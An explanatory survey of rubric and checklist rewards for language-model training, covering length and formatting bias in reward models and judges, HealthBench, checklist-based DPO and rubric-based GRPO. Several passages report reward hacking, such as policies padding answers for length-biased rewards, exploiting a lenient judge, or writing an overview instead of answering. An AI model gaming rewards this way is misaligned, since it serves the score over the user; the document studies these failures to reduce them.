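# Rubrics and checklists as reward criteria for language-model training: what they make explicit and what they omit

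## What a rubric reward is and what it was meant to fix

A rubric reward is a score used to train a language model, based on how well the model's answer meets a written list of requirements. The list is called a rubric, and each item on it is a criterion, usually with a weight. For each prompt, a person or a language model writes down what a good answer should contain and what it should avoid. A second language model checks the answer against each criterion, a formula combines the verdicts into one number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "rubric" to educational measurement, where a rubric turns an examiner's unstated sense of quality into standards that a different examiner can apply to the same work.

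Developers turned to rubrics mainly for tasks whose results no program can check, such as giving medical advice or writing a long answer to a research question. Earlier rewards for these tasks came from models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. These models had a well-documented tendency to give higher scores to longer or more elaborately formatted answers, whether or not the content was better. Rubrics were meant to fix this, since an extra paragraph or a row of bullet points should earn nothing unless a criterion rewards it.

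### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the next action. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and each action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The policy writes one or more answers to a prompt, each answer receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-reward ones more probable. The reward is only a number, without an explanation, so the results of training depend heavily on how that number is assigned.

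For some tasks, a program can supply the reward by running tests on code or comparing a final figure with the known solution. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe credits much of the recent progress in reasoning models to these rewards, and points out that they are reliable because they depend on a checkable outcome, which also limits them to tasks that have one. For example, there is no set of tests to run on an answer to a question about neck pain.

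For the remaining tasks the usual recipe has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe in two stages. People first read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a reward model on thousands of these picks. The reward model gives each answer a single overall score $R$, fitted so that the probability of answer 1 beating answer 2 is

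$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters here; a gap of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred. In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise its average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Rubric scores can be used in either part of this process, to pick the preferred answer in a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO) or as the reward in an algorithm such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

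Developers can also prompt a general-purpose language model, called a judge, to grade answers instead of training a reward model. The judge can compare two answers or give one answer a mark, say from 1 to 10, and it costs far less than a panel of people. Wolfe lists the known weaknesses of judges, which include favouring the answer that comes first in the prompt, longer answers, and the judge's own writing. In a rubric reward, the judge has the smaller job of deciding whether an answer meets a given criterion. Some papers call it a verifier.

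A preference label records that one answer beat another, but not why. If the winning answers are also longer on average, a reward model can fit the labels fairly well by measuring length.

### What the reward models were rewarding

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward from reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets and compared answers before and after reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions with human preference labels, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared rewards only between answers in the same 20-token length band, 2% of the total gain on WebGPT remained. The figure was 27% on a set of synthetic dialogues and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answers were already close to the length limit and had little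 room to grow.

A second experiment replaced the reward model with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. Policies trained this way beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for policies trained on the real reward model. Simulated annotators made these comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues note that they may favour long answers. But a preference for length cannot fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text and won only 48% of the time. Whether or not the annotators favour length, the reward model trained on human preferences did little better than a reward for length alone.

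On WebGPT, balancing the preference data by length removed the correlation with length, but it also reduced the reward model's accuracy in picking the preferred answer from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. One of the most common causes is length bias, an evaluator's tendency to give a longer answer a higher score even when the added text does not improve it. Longer answers are often more informative, so a correlation between length and score does not prove bias.

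Judges showed the same tendency. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, had GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model with itself, which gives a win rate of 50% by construction, and then changed only the instruction about length. The model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Their correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the instruction's difficulty and the difference in length, and then sets the length term to zero. With this correction, the same model's win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models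 (a rank correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94, though with 38 models the improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance). The method corrects a leaderboard after the judging is done and does not by itself supply a better reward for training.

Layout turned out to matter as much as length. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested several formatting habits, using 200 pairs of answers for each that were identical except for that habit. A judge with no preference would choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, the one with emojis in 86.75% and the one with a list in 75.75%. Mixing just 0.7% of list-favouring examples into a reward model's training set raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Presentation bias means giving a higher score for formatting, tone or self-description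 when the content is no better. Self-description is included because a model can write that its answer covers the full derivation when the answer doesn't contain one.

One of the reward models Zhang and colleagues tested, ArmoRM, is relevant to rubrics because it scores several named qualities of an answer separately before combining them. It was close to neutral on lists (50.5%) and emojis (55%), but it preferred bold text in 98% of pairs. Splitting the judgement into parts seems to have helped with the biases toward lists and emojis but not with the bias toward bold text.

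Newer reward models do not always favour longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a choice between a right and a wrong answer to grade-school mathematics problems, with the right answer in either a short version of about 170 words or a padded version of about 480. Length had some effect on all five. The oldest favoured padding, as earlier work would predict, but several of the newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, favoured short answers and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one. The models also still favoured a confident tone, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer came with an expression of doubt. A rubric reward therefore has to beat reward models whose faults are more varied than those Singhal and colleagues described in 2023, and comparing it with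 an old reward model makes it look better than it is.

### From written rules to rubrics

Grading against written statements is older than the recent rubric papers. For Sparrow, a chatbot DeepMind described in 2022, human raters judged whether an answer had broken a particular rule from a written set. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published the same year, a language model took over much of that work, using written principles to revise and compare answers. According to Wolfe, this approach started in safety training because safety policies change often, and editing a list costs much less than collecting new human preferences each time.

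OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) broke the safety policy down further, into short true-or-false statements about a response, for example that it contains an apology or that it contains a judgemental remark. A model judged each statement, and the reward combined its judgements. Evaluations of instruction-following also began to use smaller criteria. InFoBench (2024) split each instruction into yes/no questions, and TICK (2024) had a language model write the questions. Such a list is a checklist, which is a rubric whose criteria are yes/no questions, usually drawn from one user's instruction. Chen and colleagues call these rubrics "atomic" because each criterion is a minimal claim that is either true or false of the answer. They distinguish them from "analytic" rubrics, which grade broader qualities such as coherence on a scale.

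HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, did the most of any benchmark to make rubrics familiar. According to the comparison in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), it has 5,000 health conversations, most of them model-generated, and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 does the grading. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10, and that the benchmark score is an average in which every conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has.

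Physician authorship gives these criteria some authority. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared the 1,135 criteria of a related set, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines. Of these, 150 concerned non-medical matters such as formatting or asking the user for context. Guidelines supported 881 of the other 985 and contradicted 28. Physicians do not always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion, so no judge can agree with all of them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a disagreement rate of 22.5% in HealthBench's own validation data, which covers 34 distinct criteria and the verdicts of 186 physicians. The rate rises to 30% for criteria about seeking context.

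A full score on a medical rubric is also a strange target by ordinary clinical standards. For their own Chinese benchmark, which has 30 criteria per case, Zheng and colleagues asked hospital physicians to answer 285 cases and had other physicians grade the answers. The average answer met 10 criteria. The physicians who answered were mostly residents, and doctors don't try to meet 30 criteria when they answer a question. Still, training a policy to raise its rubric score pushes it to meet many more criteria than those physicians did.

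In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) took HealthBench-style rubrics from grading into reinforcement learning. One reason they gave was that reward models tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting. Wolfe argues more generally that a detailed rubric makes the judge more reliable and so leaves less to exploit. That is a prediction about training, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) already cites a case in which answers grew longer under a rubric reward. Settling the question requires a measurement that the training did not optimise, such as having a judge compare answers without seeing the rubric.

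### One prompt, three criteria

Gunjal and colleagues write a rubric as a set of criteria, each paired with a weight. A judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the weight sets how much it counts. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric for the question of how the pH of water depends on temperature. An answer earns 10 points for saying that the pH of pure water changes with temperature, and 4 for saying that one should report the temperature along with the pH.

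Criteria of that kind belong to one prompt, while general criteria apply to every prompt, such as that the answer is concise or contains correct information. A general list takes little work because somebody writes it once, but Gunjal and colleagues found that a policy trained on a fixed general list did worse than policies trained on prompt-specific rubrics. They attributed this to the general list missing each question's requirements and typical errors. Many rubrics mix both kinds of criteria. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, about 42% of the criteria occur in a single case, while others, on communication or safety, recur across many.

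Wang and colleagues also print a HealthBench prompt with some of its criteria. The user has a sore neck from leaning over a phone, is fairly sure that it is no emergency, and wants to know how to improve their posture. Three criteria appear:

- +9 for direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture;
- +6 for advice to limit texting and make more calls;
- −5 if the answer does not advise seeking professional help should headaches, tingling or weakness get worse, or numbness develop.

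The full rubric is longer. The reward is the sum of the weights whose criteria the judge marks as true, divided by the sum of the positive weights alone:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $g_j$ is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. With these three criteria the denominator is 9 + 6 = 15. An answer that explains some stretches and how to hold the phone earns 9 points but loses 5 for the missing warning, so it scores 4/15. Adding a sentence about texting less and calling more raises the score to 10/15. Adding another on when to see a doctor removes the deduction and gives the answer full marks.

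| What the answer contains | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | −5 | −0.33 |
| Posture advice | 9 − 5 = 4 | 0.27 |
| Posture advice, fewer texts and more calls | 9 + 6 − 5 = 10 | 0.67 |
| Posture advice and the warning | 9 | 0.60 |
| All three | 9 + 6 = 15 | 1.00 |

Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase their pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), give them positive weights and divide by the sum of all weights. If the warning were a positive criterion worth 5 points, the answers that score 4/15, 10/15 and 15/15 above would score 9/20, 15/20 and 20/20. Both methods use explicit aggregation, in which the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a formula adds up the weighted verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score.

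The third criterion penalizes an omission, so an answer can escape the penalty only by adding a sentence. It therefore works as a presence criterion, which an answer meets by including something. Its negative weight can make it look like an absence criterion, which an answer meets by avoiding something, such as a false claim or irrelevant material. All three criteria reward additional text, and every step from 4/15 to 15/15 makes the answer longer. The added sentences may well be worth having, since a patient with a numb arm should see a doctor.

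Even a rubric this small can go wrong in three ways. One is that the judge may misapply a criterion. Wang and colleagues instruct their judge to return "true" for a negative criterion when the undesirable behaviour is present, so the correct verdict on a careful answer is "false" for the third criterion. If the judge instead returns "true" because it found the warning, a perfect answer loses 5 points.

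The list may lack a criterion it needs. None of the three criteria penalizes bad advice, so an answer that met them all and also recommended a forceful twist of the neck would keep its full marks. The complete rubric may include an item that penalizes this advice, but an answer would still lose no marks for an error that the rubric's writers did not foresee.

Adding up the points can also rank answers in the wrong order, even when the judge is right on every criterion and the list is complete. An answer with posture advice and the tip about phone calls scores 10/15, while one with posture advice and the warning about numbness scores 9/15. On these three criteria, training would favour the first answer, even though it leaves out when to see a doctor.

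## How criteria become a training signal

A rubric score changes the policy only through a training method, which uses the score either to pick the preferred answer in a pair or as the reward itself. In both cases the policy is not shown the criteria and learns only from its answers' scores.

### Checklists that pick the preferred answer

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used checklists to choose preferences. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), although its training step is DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs. They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write a checklist for each, with an importance weight from 0 to 100 on every item. The policy was a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.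 From there the procedure has five steps:

1. The policy writes two answers to each instruction, at a sampling temperature high enough to make them vary.
2. The 72-billion-parameter model, now acting as judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 on each checklist item. It does this 25 times per item, and the average becomes the score.
3. Where a program can check an item exactly (whether the letter R appears at least three times, say), the model also writes that program. A pass counts as 100 and a fail as 0, and the result is averaged with the judge's score.
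4. The weighted mean of the item scores gives each answer one number.
5. Only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item go into training, with the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

Because step 3 averages the program's score with the judge's, an answer that fails an exact test can still get 50 out of 100 on that item if the judge gives it 100.

Two examples from Viswanathan and colleagues show how checklist scores can differ from other scores. A user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", and one of the two answers was a jumble of several languages. The judge gave both answers 100 without a checklist, but with one it gave the good translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. The program check passed both. Another user asked for a sentence with the word "dense". Both answers were fine, and the checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6. Skywork, a reward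 model trained on preferences, gave the same two sentences 33.1 and 8.0. Step 5 would probably discard this pair based on the checklist scores, but Skywork's scores would make the first sentence look clearly better.

In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so Viswanathan and colleagues added the same item to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. The item covers whether the answer addresses the request directly, contains no unnecessary material, and has a suitable tone.

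DPO then trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the preference formula that developers fit reward models with, but computes each answer's score $R_i$ from the policy itself:

$$R_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives answer $i$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$ is the same probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the policy moves from that model. Training raises the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's by making the preferred answer more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model.

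The label keeps very little of what the checklist measured. A pair with mean scores of 97 and 40 gets the same label as one with 71 and 70. The preferred answer can even have scored lower on the item used to select the pair, if it scored enough higher on other items.

### What checklist training improved

Viswanathan and colleagues compared RLCF with DPO on preferences from other sources. These included the reward models Skywork and ArmoRM, as well as the same 72-billion-parameter judge with a nearly identical prompt and the same number of scores (25), but no checklist. The table covers three instruction-following benchmarks. IFEval mostly tests format constraints, and its "loose" score is based on a slightly tidied version of the answer. The FollowBench column gives the share of answers that met every constraint in the instruction.

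| Policy | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| DPO with Skywork | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 |
| DPO with ArmoRM | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 |
| DPO with a single judge score | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 |
| DPO with checklists (RLCF) | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

RLCF scored highest in every column, but its margins varied. On FollowBench it gained 3.9 points while the three alternatives lost ground. On InFoBench it beat ArmoRM by only 0.6 points. Its strict IFEval score barely changed, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their trained models varied enough on IFEval that slight differences could be noise. RLCF's main benefit on IFEval was avoiding the losses that the other methods caused.

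The comparison with the single judge is the most informative because the judge model is the same and the main change is the checklist. The gap is 8 points on InFoBench and 5 on FollowBench. Programs explain only part of it, since RLCF without them still reached 73.8 on FollowBench. Having the judge score every answer on the same four qualities (instruction-following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty) was not enough either. InFoBench rose to 80.0, but both IFEval scores fell below the starting model's.

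How the checklists were written also affected the results. The main results use checklists that the 72-billion-parameter model wrote after seeing several flawed answers. When the model wrote them from the instruction alone, the FollowBench score was 72.8, and both IFEval scores were slightly lower after training than before.

Viswanathan and colleagues also broke the FollowBench gain down by type of constraint. The score improved most, from 60.0 to 66.4, on "content" constraints, which narrow what an open question is asking for. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists make the policy attend to the whole instruction, but the breakdown does not fit this explanation well. Without the programs, the content score was 55.2, below the starting model's 60.0, even though a program can seldom check a content constraint. Swings this large suggest that the scores for single types of constraint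 are noisy.

These benchmarks also resemble the training reward. InFoBench's yes/no questions are a checklist, so a policy trained on checklists has practised something close to the test. On general chat, where a judge picks between whole answers, the policy trained with Skywork had higher win rates than the one trained on checklists. Checklist scores were also worse than either reward model at predicting the preferred answer in most categories of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Their accuracy on the safety comparisons was 71.4%, against 90.5% for ArmoRM. A scorer can evidently agree less with preference labels and still be better for training a model to follow instructions, but these figures don't support using checklists of this kind for safety training.

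RLCF helped less when the model had not yet learned to follow instructions. Starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the average FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, while ordinary fine-tuning on the WildChat conversations raised it to 55.8. The gap was wider on the hardest level of FollowBench, where RLCF scored 28.3 and fine-tuning scored 40.3. Leaving out the program checks raised RLCF's average to 55.3. RLCF beat fine-tuning on IFEval and, by one point, on InFoBench. One likely reason for the weak FollowBench result is that the preference method only chooses between answers the policy wrote itself. If a model rarely satisfies five constraints at once, both answers fail in most pairs for such instructions, and the model learns little about how to succeed from preferring the better of the two.

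The published abstract reports that the method also improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct, so the gains are not limited to Qwen models. Viswanathan and colleagues describe this training as off-policy, meaning that the answers in the pairs did not come from the model being trained.

Most of the compute goes to grading the answers. With 25 scores per item, grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with about three hours for DPO training. Using five scores per item cut grading to 40 hours and worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

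### The rubric score as the reward

Gunjal and colleagues use the score directly. In the explicit version of their method, the reward is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $c_j(x, y)$ is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, on criterion $j$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Dividing by the total weight makes 1 the maximum for every prompt, however long its rubric. With a single criterion, that the final answer matches a known solution, the formula becomes the checkable reward already familiar from mathematics.

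The model that writes the rubric labels each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights for these labels by hand, at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. In the implicit version, the judge receives the labels and gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. The developer doesn't have to choose weights, but nobody can see how much each criterion contributed to the score.

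Both versions train the policy with GRPO. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, 16 of them in these experiments, and each answer's reward is compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all $G$ answers in the group, and $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more probable and one with a negative advantage less probable. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training pushes the probabilities of useful and useless sentences in that answer in the same direction.

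Suppose the policy writes four answers to the neck-pain prompt, all with good posture advice. The first has nothing else, the second adds the tip about texting less and calling more, the third adds the warning about when to see a doctor, and the fourth has both. The middle columns of the table use the HealthBench weights of +9, +6 and −5. The last two columns use Gunjal and colleagues' category weights, assuming the rubric's writer labelled the posture advice Essential, the phone tip Important and the missing warning a Pitfall.

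| Answer | Reward, HealthBench weights | Advantage | Reward, category weights | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture advice only | 0.27 | −1.41 | 0.38 | −1.40 |
| Posture advice and phone tip | 0.67 | +0.13 | 0.65 | −0.18 |
| Posture advice and warning | 0.60 | −0.13 | 0.73 | +0.18 |
| All three | 1.00 | +1.41 | 1.00 | +1.40 |

GRPO mainly encourages the complete answer and discourages the bare one under either set of weights, but the two middle answers swap ranks. It slightly discourages the answer with the warning but no phone tip under the HealthBench weights, and slightly encourages it under the category weights.

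The posture advice has the largest weight in both rubrics, but it has no effect in this group because a criterion affects the advantages only if the policy's answers score differently on it. All four answers contain the advice, so it raises every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes that amount. For the same reason, taking away 5 points for a missing warning is equivalent to giving 5 points for including one. Giving points makes every sum 5 higher than taking them away would, so the four advantages are the same under either rule once GRPO has subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation.

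### When a group of answers teaches nothing

Now suppose all four answers contain the posture advice and the phone tip but not the warning. Each scores 0.67, which is also the mean, so the numerator is zero for every answer. The standard deviation is zero too, and in practice the training code sets all four advantages to zero. The policy gets no training signal from the prompt, even though the rubric has a criterion for the missing warning. GRPO can reinforce the warning only if at least one sampled answer includes it.

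Groups with equal scores are common when the reward is a single yes or no. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, work out how common. If each answer succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $G$ answers get the same reward is

$$p^G + (1 - p)^G$$

On a prompt with a 10% success rate, a group of eight answers gives no signal 43% of the time. A group of 16 lowers this to about 19% but requires writing and judging twice as many answers.

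A rubric gives partial credit, so it should produce fewer ties. Bansal and colleagues tested this on a small model that rewrites users' questions into better search queries. Their reward blended a graded measure of the search results with a judge's marks on four criteria. Rewards differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% under a yes/no reward, though more than half the groups still had no differences to learn from. Retrieval improved by up to 6% over training with sparse rewards. This is good evidence for graded rewards in general, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the rubric.

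Dividing by the standard deviation also turns small differences in score into large advantages. Suppose the judge wrongly decides that one of the four answers lacking the warning includes it. That answer now scores 1.00 and gets an advantage of +1.73, larger than the +1.41 that the complete answer earned in the first group. The other three get −0.58. A group that should have produced no training signal now strongly reinforces an answer that is no better than the rest. Random errors of this kind may cancel out over many prompts, but a mistake that the judge makes regularly will not.

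Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, filtered prompts before training to remove uninformative ones. They sampled eight answers to each prompt from the starting model and kept the prompt only if at least one answer got no credit on an essential criterion. This cut one of their datasets from 38,870 prompts to 9,551 and lowered the starting model's average reward from 0.82 to 0.42. The rule removes prompts the model already handles well but keeps those on which all eight answers fail, which can also produce ties.

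They also rescaled the scores on each criterion within a group before adding them up. Some of their criteria measure how closely a text matches a target, and answers with one mistake and with ten can both score above 0.9. In a plain sum, such a criterion hardly affects the ranking next to one whose scores range from 0 to 1. Spreading out its scores within the group restores its influence. If every answer falls below the pass mark, rescaling cannot lift any of them above it.

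### Results on medical questions

In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. The model-written rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. The implicit version did best overall. It beat a policy trained on a judge's plain 1–10 score by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

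Gunjal and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of giving the judge more information. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. Some judges saw a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model, and some rubrics were based on such an answer.

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
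| Judge's 1–10 score | 23.9 |
| Judge's 1–10 score, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

All three rubric rows use implicit aggregation, so in every row but the first the judge has the same task, to give a mark from 1 to 10, and only the material it reads differs. Without a reference answer, adding a rubric raised the score by 8.1 points. Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric raised it by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric instead added another 4.2. Crediting the rubric with the whole difference between 23.9 and 35.9 would therefore overstate its effect.

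Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant significantly surpasses the score with a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. The set-up in the table's last row scored 35.9, while what appears to be the same set-up scored 37.2 in another of their experiments, so a difference of about a point could easily be variation between training runs. The table therefore does not show that model-written rubrics are better than the physicians' own.

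Removing the category labels made no clear difference. The policy scored 37.2 with the full rubric and 38.8 without the labels. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the model-written pitfalls were too generic to penalise much, because writing a good pitfall requires anticipating what the policy will get wrong.

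GPT-4o-mini both assigned the rewards in these experiments and graded the HealthBench answers. If it tends to credit answers for things they don't contain, the policy will learn to exploit this, and the evaluation will count the result as an improvement. The baselines were trained with the same judge, so sharing a judge doesn't automatically favour rubrics. But the rubric-trained policies were rewarded for meeting lists of criteria as GPT-4o-mini interprets them, and the test scores answers the same way.

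Two other results help check this. The rubric-trained policy also did better on GPQA-Diamond, which has answer keys, although by much less. Gunjal and colleagues repeated the medical training with Qwen models as judges. Using the rubric instead of a plain score added 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter judge, 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter one and 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The gains with the two larger Qwen judges are too small to count, although they read the results as a consistent advantage across judge sizes.

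### Newer results with a separate grader

Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to supply rewards during training and GPT-4o-mini to grade the final answers in testing. They told GPT-4o-mini to quote supporting text for each content criterion. Their method also addresses a weakness of GRPO, which gives a whole answer one number that doesn't show which parts earned it. Before reinforcement learning, they gave a larger teacher model the rubric and had the policy write answers without it. At each token of an answer, training moved the policy's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Researchers call this on-policy distillation, because the policy learns from the teacher's corrections to its own text.

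The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. ResearchQA and RubricHub Science are collections of research and science questions with rubrics.

| Training | HealthBench | ResearchQA | RubricHub Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.651 |
| Distillation only | 0.582 | 0.614 | 0.705 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher's answers, then reinforcement learning | 0.607 | 0.721 | 0.815 |
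| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.829 |

Distillation followed by reinforcement learning scored highest on all three benchmarks. It also scored highest for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and, on HealthBench, for Llama-3.1-8B. Reinforcement learning on a rubric reward raised the distilled policy's score by 9 to 18 points out of 100, as graded by a judge not used in training.

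The comparison between the first two rows depends on which model grades the answers. With the training judge, distillation alone scored lower than reinforcement learning alone on all three benchmarks. With GPT-4o-mini, the two were level on HealthBench and distillation was ahead on RubricHub Science. GPT-4o-mini also had stricter instructions, which may explain part of the difference. Still, part of reinforcement learning's gain on the science questions evidently appeared only when the training judge did the grading.

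Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Yu and colleagues, at Huawei, trained a larger one, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which takes images as well as text. Most of their questions had checkable final answers, so they could compare a rubric reward with a reward for the final answer alone. Each rubric had about three criteria. For roughly 60% of the criteria, a language model extracted the relevant value from the answer and a program then checked whether it met the criterion. An answer that failed an essential criterion received zero reward, however well it did on optional ones.

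The starting model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks. Training on the final answer alone raised this to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on the dataset, and the rubric reward raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2, an advantage of 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points on the three datasets. Most of the benchmarks have fixed answers that simple rules can check, so a lenient judge cannot account for much of the gain. However, Yu and colleagues reported whichever saved version of the model did best on these same 15 benchmarks, so the scores for both methods are somewhat optimistic. The rubric had less to add here than in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiments, because the policy already had a reliable reward for getting the answer right, while the alternative in the medical experiments was a judge's overall impression.

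## What written criteria make explicit

A rubric shows which requirements went into the reward and how much each one counts. If the judge gave a separate verdict on each criterion, people can also see which ones an answer failed. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026), in *Prosa*, argue that a single overall score hides the judge's reasoning, because it merges many considerations into one number, and that it is also harder to reproduce.

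One of the medical rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues published is a good example. The question describes a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer works out a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends only about 150 at first, to avoid correcting too fast. GPT-4o turned the question and this answer into seven criteria:

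| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard formula | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 4 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | Important | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 3 |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 2 |
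| Gives the full amount without mentioning the risks of overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 |

A doctor can dispute this list line by line. They may think 150 mEq is the wrong dose, or that getting the formula right should count for less than recommending a safe amount. If an answer gets the formula right but recommends all 780 mEq at once, separate verdicts show which part was wrong, which a single mark of 6 out of 10 would not.

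Mistakes in a written rubric are also visible. One of Gunjal and colleagues' science questions is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The rubric repeats the misspelling and gives 4 points for explaining what immulcifiers do.

Verdicts on individual criteria are harder to inspect than the list of criteria. *RubricHub* (2026) separates criteria that a program can check, such as a word count, from those that need a judge, such as depth of reasoning or tone. Anyone can repeat a word count, but a verdict on depth depends on what the judge takes "depth" to mean. With implicit aggregation, readers can inspect only the list and the final mark, because there are no separate verdicts.

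### What a good list needs

Gunjal and colleagues want a rubric to draw on expert knowledge, cover many aspects of quality (including common mistakes), and mark some criteria as more important than others. They also want each criterion to be self-contained, so that a judge can check it without looking anything up.

Viswanathan and colleagues want yes/no questions that each cover a single aspect, which makes them easier to check. They also prefer questions with objective answers, because earlier research suggests that rewarding a bad answer by mistake harms reinforcement learning more than failing to reward a good one. They define an answer as acceptable if and only if it passes every item, so a checklist that omits a requirement is faulty. Their reward is more lenient because it averages the item scores.

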